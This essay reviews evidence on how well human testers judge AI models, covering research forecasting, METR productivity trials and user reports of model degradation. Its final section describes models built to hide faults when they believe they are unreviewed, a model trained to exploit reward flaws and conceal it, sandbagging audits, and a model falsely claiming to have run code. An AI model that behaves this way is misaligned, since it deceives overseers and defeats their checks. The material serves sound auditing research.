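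Three readers are too few to show how much trained readers disagree about models in general, and both this study and Chakrabarty's used models from 2024. Newer models may have fewer of the clichés that experts disliked, so the gap between experts and general readers could be smaller now. To rely on a tester's taste today, a developer would have to compare her blind choices on its current models with those of trained readers and users.

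## Estimating how well a model or method performs

After a few hours of use, testers form impressions of how many questions a model will get right, which of two training methods will score higher, or how much time a model saves its users. No single answer from a model shows any of these. Unlike the merit of a poem, they can be measured, so it is possible to find out how far off an estimate was. But testers seldom see the measurements, and they can't measure the time saved from their own work.

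### Betting on research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked whether researchers can predict which of two ideas will work better. Each question described two methods with the same purpose, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training), and named the benchmarks used to compare them. The right answer was the method that had won on more benchmarks. The methods and results came from conference papers. Wen and colleagues only paired methods that had been compared in the same paper, so differences in testing between papers couldn't decide the outcome.

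Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs. Each pair had five judges, all familiar with its topic. About two thirds had published on the topic, and the rest had read widely about it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority judgment was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

The paper also gives a higher figure, 60.0%, for the best researcher on each topic. But Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so luck inflates the figure. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average about 69%. The researchers' verdicts overlapped more than coin tosses would, which leaves less room for a lucky high score, so the 60% doesn't prove that they did worse than chance, but it isn't evidence of skill either.

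The researchers shared some ideas about what works. Individual verdicts matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, whereas five people guessing at random would match their own majority 68.8% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Since the researchers were no more accurate than chance, some of their shared ideas were probably wrong, as were those of Jakesch's participants about machine writing. One may have been that mathematical sophistication is a good sign, since the researchers were often misled on pairs where the more mathematical method had lost.

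### What a model learned from 6,000 outcomes

Wen and colleagues then gave the task to language models. Models without special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a search tool that found relevant papers. The team fine-tuned another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with the winner marked. This raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77% on 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. On the 45 pairs that the researchers had judged, the fine-tuned model got 29 right, or 64.4%. A model's answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two descriptions appeared in the opposite order.

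The 77% result has a margin of error of about two percentage points. It suggests that descriptions of methods contain valid cues to which method will perform better, which is Kahneman and Klein's first condition. A second team, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), found much the same in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. A small model they trained on most of these pairs got 77.1% of the rest right, while the much larger GPT-5, without that training, got 61.1%.

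The evidence that experts miss these cues is much weaker. The model got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the researchers got 22. If their errors were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the model right on 15 of those and the researchers on 8. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Wen and colleagues would have needed about 160 pairs to detect a gap of this size reliably (80% power at the 5% level). We also can't compare the researchers' 48.9% with the model's 77%, because the paper describes the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the model also did worse on them than on the rest.

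There is still good reason to expect experts' intuition to be poor here, because they see few outcomes. In a later test, Wen and colleagues used ideas that other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. At that rate, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year would see about 19 outcomes a year, while the model was trained on 6,000. She can read about far more methods than she can try, but papers report the result along with the method, so she never has to predict it. Methods that fail are also less likely to become papers, which is an example of Hogarth's mismatch of missing cases.

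Feedback was not enough for every model either. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7% after training on the same pairs, probably because it was weaker and knew less about recent research. GPT-4.1 also lost its whole advantage when Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before the verdict. They suspect that because the model started near chance, it had few sound reasons to learn from. Mule and colleagues got better results from a different kind of reasoning training, but their model still reached only 71.4% when it explained itself, compared with 77.1% when it just gave a verdict. In both studies, the models learned something about which methods win that their explanations didn't capture. Russell's expert readers also seemed to know more than they could put into a guidebook.

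It is less clear whether the models learned about methods or about papers. Authors tend to compare their own method with rivals that it beats, so a model could score well by recognising which description is the authors' own. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts and found that the model did about equally well whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method's description did not mislead it. They also tested 289 other superficial differences suggested by a language model. On average, the fine-tuned model was right on 81% of pairs where such a difference favoured the winner and 69% where it did not. Superficial features may therefore explain some of its success, but not most of it.

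The implemented ideas were the cleanest test because nobody had published them. The model got 21 of 33 comparisons right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well 8% of the time.

Judging research ideas is also quite different from testing a model. Wen's researchers read two summaries without trying anything out. A tester can ask the model as many questions as she likes, which gives her cues they lacked. Her difficulty is deciding how much she can infer from each answer about how the model would respond to questions she hasn't asked.

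### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a model's answer to one question form beliefs about how it will do on another. They called the rule people use to do this the human generalization function. The models they tested are now old, but the problem they described doesn't depend on a particular model.

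In the researchers' online survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles, and the survey didn't name the models. For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people didn't change their estimate. They sensibly assumed that a correct answer about physics was no evidence of how the model would do on Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates and used more of those in later rounds, collecting 18,972 examples in total. The small model could predict from the text of the questions when people would revise their estimates, so people's inferences followed regular patterns.

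Regular patterns can still be wrong, and a better model could then serve people worse. In an example from the paper, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good as the first on every question. But someone who has tried both may use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus.

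Suppose people ask a model 100 questions of each kind they trust it with. They trust the first model with one kind, and it gets all 100 answers right. They trust the second with three kinds, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is more useful if a wrong answer does little harm, but people are better off with the first, weaker model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

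Vafa and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions that people would trust them with. When mistakes mattered a lot, the trend reversed, and GPT-4 could do worse than less capable models, because a short interaction made people overconfident about the largest models. However, the researchers predicted which questions people would give to each model from patterns in the survey, without observing anyone using the models for real work. The result therefore depends on people acting on their beliefs in the way the researchers assumed.

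People may be judging models by a rule that works well for judging other people. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems can nearly always solve easy ones, but this is less reliably true of a language model. An experienced tester has probably seen a model do something difficult and then fail at something simple, and may have learned to check the simple things separately. She may also have learned which abilities went together in last year's models and wrongly assume that they still do. Vafa's respondents were ordinary survey-takers who judged from one answer at a time, so the study can't show which of these is more common among experienced testers. A developer could find out by giving its testers and some novices the same pairs of questions, with answers from a current model, and checking whose estimates better matched what the model got right.

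Direct comparisons of experienced and inexperienced people on this kind of task seem to be rare. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem, predicting how well a model performs in a language with no published results. The paper's best automated system missed the true score by about 10 points out of 100 on average. The paper also includes a human evaluation, but the main results compare the system with five other automated ones, so they don't show whether experience helps people make such predictions.

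### The task nobody does twice

A programmer who fixes a bug with a model's help knows roughly how long it took. To know how much time the model saved, she would also have to know how long the same bug would have taken her without it. She can't find out by fixing it again, because she now knows how. Every estimate of time saved is a comparison with the counterfactual, the version of events that didn't happen.

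METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that measured how accurate such estimates are (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. After the trial, they estimated how much AI had affected their speed.

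| Early 2025 | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

AI had slowed the programmers down, but they believed it had sped them up. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower end of the interval is far from what they believed. Many hours of practice with the tools barely changed their estimate of the speedup, which fell from 24% to 20% and was still 39 points from the measured value.

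The programmers probably erred mostly in estimating how long their tasks would have taken without AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. To believe that AI had saved 20% of the time, a programmer would have to think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The programmers were fairly accurate about the time they had actually spent. In tasks with screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24% using the times the programmers reported and 25% using the recordings.

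The programmers worked both with and without AI but didn't notice the difference, and none of them could have learned it from their own work during the trial, however carefully they kept track. On average, each completed only eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without, and the tasks varied greatly in length. Going by the programmers' own forecasts, the standard deviation of task length was about two thirds of the average. With so few tasks, the difference between one programmer's two averages has a standard error of about a third of the average task length, easily enough to hide a 19% slowdown.

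Becker and colleagues could detect the slowdown because they pooled all the tasks and corrected for difficulty. They fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coin toss made the two groups of tasks comparable on average, and including F removed much of the remaining difference in difficulty. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%. The correction made a considerable difference. A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

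The trial doesn't explain why the programmers were so far off. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, as saying that their work "does not fully speak to" the question. Some of the programmers may have judged effort instead of time. One said that work with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. With AI, they also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the results, waiting and idling. One read Twitter while waiting. Those minutes may not have felt like time spent on the task. This would be another case of answering an easier question instead of a hard one, but nobody has tested it.

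The result applies to programmers who knew large, mature projects extremely well and used the AI tools of early 2025. It does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The participants also knew whether they were using AI, and some said the trial led them to use it more than was productive. Neither point makes their estimates more accurate, because they were estimating AI's effect on their own work in that trial.

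### Knowing which tasks, but not how much

The same programmers were good at a closely related judgement, forecasting how long each task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. They get feedback on these forecasts every working day, since they can see when a task is finished.

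More surprisingly, they could roughly rank the tasks by how much AI would help, though their estimates were far too optimistic throughout. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings (at least 33%). On the other tasks, the smaller the saving they forecast, the larger the slowdown.

A programmer can judge that AI is more useful for one task than another without knowing how long either would have taken without it, because some of the relevant cues are visible. She can see that a task involves an unfamiliar tool, and AI tended to do less badly on unfamiliar tasks. One participant who had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. A programmer can also see the model edit the wrong file. But these cues don't help her judge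 whether AI saves any time on average.

A tester's estimates may be useful in the same way. If she says that a new model saves her 30% on data analysis and 10% on debugging, her ranking of the two tasks is more trustworthy than either number. A developer could use the ranking to choose which tasks to study, then measure the savings separately.

### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on it the following February. The trial had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). The measured effect has moved from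 a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, although both new intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI may have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

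It has thus become harder for researchers, as well as programmers, to observe how work would have gone without AI. In early 2025, METR could still randomly assign people's ordinary tasks to be done with or without it. The more useful people believe a tool is, the less willing they are to work without it, which makes it harder to find out whether they are right. Someone testing a new model can run into the same problem if she switches all her work to it in the first week, because she will soon have no recent work with the old model for comparison.

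*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a later analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, supports the idea that programmers know where AI helps most. It estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The largest estimated speed-up for any one programmer is 25%, but that figure is probably inflated by chance, because it is the highest of 57 uncertain estimates.

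In the first trial, the programmers believed AI saved them 20% of their time when it was slowing them down, so their belief can't have come from the actual effect. The second trial's estimate for those who returned is close to 20%, but that doesn't vindicate the earlier belief. An estimate that doesn't depend on the actual effect will sometimes match it by accident, and a developer that checked only once, at the right moment, would mistake the accident for skill. METR's report on the second trial notes that some programmers claim very high speed-ups and that such claims "can be quite unreliable".

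### Asking a better question

METR still thinks that careful questions could get useful information from people's estimates. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. It asked how much faster AI made their work and also how much more valuable. These can differ, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of three days, but the display might matter so little to her project that she wouldn't have built it without AI.

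The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On the three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the spread comes from the wording. One question asked how long the same work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of its value would have remained. METR designed these two questions so that the answers would be roughly inverse, but the answers were noticeably inconsistent. Respondents seem to have been estimating the counterfactual as they answered, since people who already knew it would have given consistent answers.

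Working three times as fast would cut the time spent on the same tasks by 67%. That is far more than either estimate from the second trial, but the survey covered different people using newer tools a few months later, so we can't treat the whole gap as error. Seven people reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the questions about value. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

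METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR weakly favors the view that this made their estimates more accurate. If so, people can improve their estimates by learning how wrong others were in a similar position, even without knowing how they themselves would have done without AI. A developer could give its testers such results before asking them how much better a new model is. But METR also thinks its employees may have overcorrected, or that AI may have been less useful for their kind of work. The survey didn't measure what anyone's work would have been worth without AI, so it can't show whether the employees' lower estimates were more accurate.

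## Users' reports that a familiar model has got worse

People who use one model daily often report that it has got worse. They can compare its answers today with those they remember from last month, whereas a programmer can't see how her work would have gone without AI. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise, and daily users have had plenty of chances to learn what is normal for their model. Developers have confirmed some of these reports, sometimes after their own tests had found nothing wrong. Other reports remain unexplained, and people also seem to judge a model more harshly over time even when it hasn't changed.

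### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. By late August they had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the investigation found three faults, all in the systems that run the models rather than in the models themselves.

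| Fault | Dates | Known extent | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| A wrong setting corrupted text as the model produced it | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code |
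| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

While the routing fault lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports conflicted.

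Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group) missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Nobody immediately connected the complaints to the change.

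Users' reports helped engineers find the causes, especially when the reports described a specific change or included an example. Engineers first saw the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. They later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and withdrew the faulty code there too. They couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

### Noticing a change without knowing its cause

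Most complaints required more judgement than spotting a Thai greeting in an English answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code*, programmers said that Claude ignored its own plan, spoiled their code and misreported what it had changed. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling the model, or of serving quantised versions, which save computing power by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Others blamed the users' long conversations or growing codebases. The guesses that The Decoder lists don't include misrouted requests or a compiler bug.

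Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand. Outsiders can't check this, but the faults it found don't support the theory that it does. Users were poorly placed to work out the cause, because they saw only the answers and many different faults can produce the same bad answer. Long use of Claude teaches people how it normally answers, but not how Anthropic distributes requests. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had the code, found that the compiler bug came and went depending on whether they had switched on their debugging tools.

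GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 shows how one wave of complaints can combine several grievances. ChatGPT's new "autoswitcher" was supposed to choose a suitable model for each message. The next day Sam Altman wrote that it had not worked for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users who thought the new model was performing badly were therefore right, at least for those hours. But nobody had used GPT-5 in ChatGPT long enough to know what was normal for it, so users were comparing it with older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who were upset because a workflow had broken or they missed GPT-4o's personality. Repairing the switcher couldn't satisfy them, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

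### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic again confirmed that users had noticed real changes, and listed three in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before acting, and users soon said it felt less intelligent. On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but it kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude write worse code.

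Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from the company. Users had the advantage, regardless of expertise, of using the public version in long, interrupted sessions that the company's tests hadn't covered.

These complaints are weaker evidence than they seem that users perceived a difference in the tool. Claude Code users had received a message announcing the change of 4 March, so some may have thought the tool less intelligent because they knew it was thinking less.

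The instruction to keep answers short probably had too small an effect for any one person to detect by counting failures. It lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. If, for example, it cut the share of tasks Claude completed from 80% to 77%, a user would have needed about 2,300 tasks from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably (80% power at the 5% level), but Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The user could easily have noticed the shorter answers, but not how much worse the code was.

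Some experienced users measured the change instead of relying on their impressions. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. The lower default effort fits her conclusion, but it came too late to explain a decline that began in January. Techzine also reports that other users took falling benchmark scores as confirmation, until the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tests and that he found only small differences where the tests overlapped.

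In both Claude cases, users behind a sustained rise in complaints were right about a problem that Anthropic's tests had missed, which is a good reason to investigate the next such rise. But the complaints were a poor guide to the cause, and they couldn't show how large the change was or how many people it affected. Anthropic needed server logs and further tests for that.

### Complaints that remain unexplained

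Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team of engineers spent a week solely on investigating them. The team read more than 100 reports a day and tested every type of hardware and every recent version of the software. They found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse. They also found a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

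The team also found that people had begun to use Codex differently. They had connected more external tools to it, and more of their sessions were becoming so long that Codex replaced the conversation with a summary. Its performance drops with each further summary. Someone whose project had grown could therefore have correctly noticed worse results even if the model itself had not changed.

An investigation that finds no fault doesn't prove there was none. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, writes that OpenAI's investigation missed a fault in the 1 October version. He reported its cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and says the fix came the next day. That fault can't explain complaints from mid-September, though, because it dates from October.

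There is little evidence for judging other complaints. In late 2023, users said that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing tasks. Telegraf Online's *OpenAI investighează reclamații potrivit cărora ChatGPT refuză să îndeplinească diverse sarcini* reports OpenAI's reply that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. That reply leaves open whether the 11 November update was to blame. In autumn 2026, more than 60% of some 1,200 readers who voted in an Android Authority poll said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* points out that the voters chose to take part and that nobody has confirmed a cause. The voters also may not have been judging the same model, because the Gemini app can choose a model to suit the request and may move paying users to a weaker one when they reach a limit.

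A model can also change without any announcement. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day from 13 September 2026. On six days the model gave a different training cutoff date, wrote comments about 16% longer, and scored proposed reforms lower. The researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. They add that chat interface users could have noticed only by asking the model about itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

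### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Users made the same complaint about GPT-4 within months of its release. Futurism's *Touching Grass* quotes one who wrote on 14 June 2023 that the answers had been getting steadily worse for several days and had lost their creativity. A month later Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber". He suggested that people who use a model more heavily notice problems they hadn't seen before. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off, but objected that OpenAI kept changing the product without saying what had changed.

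*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On this task, the June version of GPT-4 no longer worked through the steps as the prompt asked, and its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. GPT-4 did improve at questions that require combining several facts.

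Many people took the study as proof that the complaints were right. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that a model's behaviour can change while its capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) stays the same. It also identified a flaw in the study's first version, which had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. In the newsletter's test of 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, which suggests that both versions were guessing and only the guess had changed.

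The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement with the newsletter. The newsletter had removed every number with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the study's range have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognise composites with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest.

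So on this task the June version did give worse answers to the same prompt, even if it was still capable of better ones. AI as Normal Technology concedes that this possibility is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. But the study doesn't confirm users' complaints. It didn't measure creativity, and it tested two date-stamped versions through OpenAI's programming interface, not the ChatGPT that people used. James Zou himself told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

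### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Welinder's suggestion went largely untested until Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. "Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes over the whole period, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

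The voters could still compare answers. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share, but voters judged more often that neither answer was good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think that better models had raised people's standards, or that people had begun to examine answers more closely. Harder prompts could also cause such a rise, but it remained when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, type and difficulty. These controls were fairly coarse, since the data didn't include the prompts themselves.

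This shows how a person could sincerely report a decline that never happened. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody asked the voters whether a model had changed and they didn't know which models they were judging. Someone who compares today's answer with her memory of how satisfied she used to be is using a standard that changes over time. She would do better to save some old prompts and answers, run the prompts again, and ask someone who doesn't know the dates to choose between the answers. She should run each prompt several times, since answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

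A developer can correct for changes in people's standards by having them judge unchanged models at the same time. When the researchers subtracted the monthly trend in other models' votes, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### What users find out afterwards

Users who suspect that a model has changed rarely learn whether it did. Developers publish detailed explanations mostly when they have found a cause, and the Codex report is unusual in describing a search that found no large cause. As with launches, there is hardly any record of false alarms, so we can't say what share of these complaints are right.

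The number of users makes this worse. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer. If one in 10,000 wrongly decided in a given week that it had got worse, that would be 70,000 people. Some of them will complain shortly before a real fault and feel vindicated when the explanation appears. A developer can learn more from an unusual rise in complaints, or from several people describing the same new symptom, than from the fact that people are complaining.

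After the postmortem of April 2026, some Claude users said the company had "gaslit" them (Fortune, 2026). They had learned from experience that a developer's reassurance can be wrong, but had much less chance to learn how often it is right, because users with an unfounded suspicion seldom get proof that nothing changed. This one-sided feedback, of the kind Hogarth and colleagues describe, could teach people to trust their suspicions too much.

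No published study appears to have tested whether long-standing users detect a real change better than new ones. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.18 among 139 people), perhaps because dissatisfied users had left. The Arena votes are closer to such a test. Voters active for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although the data identify them only by network address, which several people can share. But later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each month, newcomers' first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". People evidently don't need long experience on the site to hold a higher standard, though the newcomers may have used other chatbots before.

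Anthropic's routing fault could have provided the missing comparison. Users didn't know which server had answered them, so the fault was close to a blind experiment. The company could have compared how often long-time users and new users gave a thumbs-down to misrouted and correctly routed answers. If long use helps people notice a change, the gap between the two rates should be wider among long-time users. If they gave more thumbs-down ratings to both kinds of answer, that would show only that they were harder to please. The postmortem doesn't include this comparison, and the result would be reliable only if the two groups had asked for similar things.

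## Finding behaviour that does not show in conversation

The users who complained about Claude and Codex could see the bad answers. A tester can't spot other faults by intuition, however many models she has tried, because the faults appear only in situations she doesn't create or because each faulty answer looks like a good one.

### Twins that talk alike

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models to study this problem. In each pair, only one model had a hidden fault, such as overlooking flaws in the user's reasoning or leaving out obvious risks. That model showed the fault only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers.

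The researchers tried ten ways to make the models show the fault, such as writing the first words of a model's answer for it. For each method, they collected 100 answers from each model and had another language model check them for the fault. The fault appeared about equally often in the faulty models and their twins.

If a tester's prompts never include the trigger, she would have the same clean conversations with either twin, so she can't tell which one she has. She might hit a more common trigger by accident, but if one prompt in 1,000 set it off, she would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

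Kane and colleagues told the twins apart by training them further. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the suspected fault, but let the training change only 5% of the parameters (the numbers inside the model) it would normally adjust. In all five pairs, the model that already had the fault began to show it in general use sooner than its twin, presumably because extending an existing habit takes less change than learning a new one.

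The method also detected a fault that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. The researchers saw no sign of this with their test prompts, but another team's large automated search had found prompts that triggered it, and none that made Qwen lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When training was limited to 5% of the parameters, Qwen's score for faking code execution was 64% of its score with unrestricted training, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours.

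An investigator needs access to the model's training to use this method, and she has to guess the fault before she can collect examples of it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic investigation, so it's unclear how much it would add in practice.

### Investigating with more than a chat window

Searching a model for hidden faults is called alignment auditing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which four teams of people examined a model without knowing what it had been trained to pursue. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams discovered this, which is encouraging, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and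 colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2025 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which specialists at first classified only one of five models correctly.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as investigators. The agents examined each of 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations on AI safety. Four models shared each behaviour. The researchers had trained two of the four on documents describing the behaviour and two on conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to teach each model not to admit the behaviour when asked.

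The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model as a person would. In most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged one of them right.

| What the agent could do besides chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
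| Have the model write many messages in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of conversations held by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three successful configurations, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

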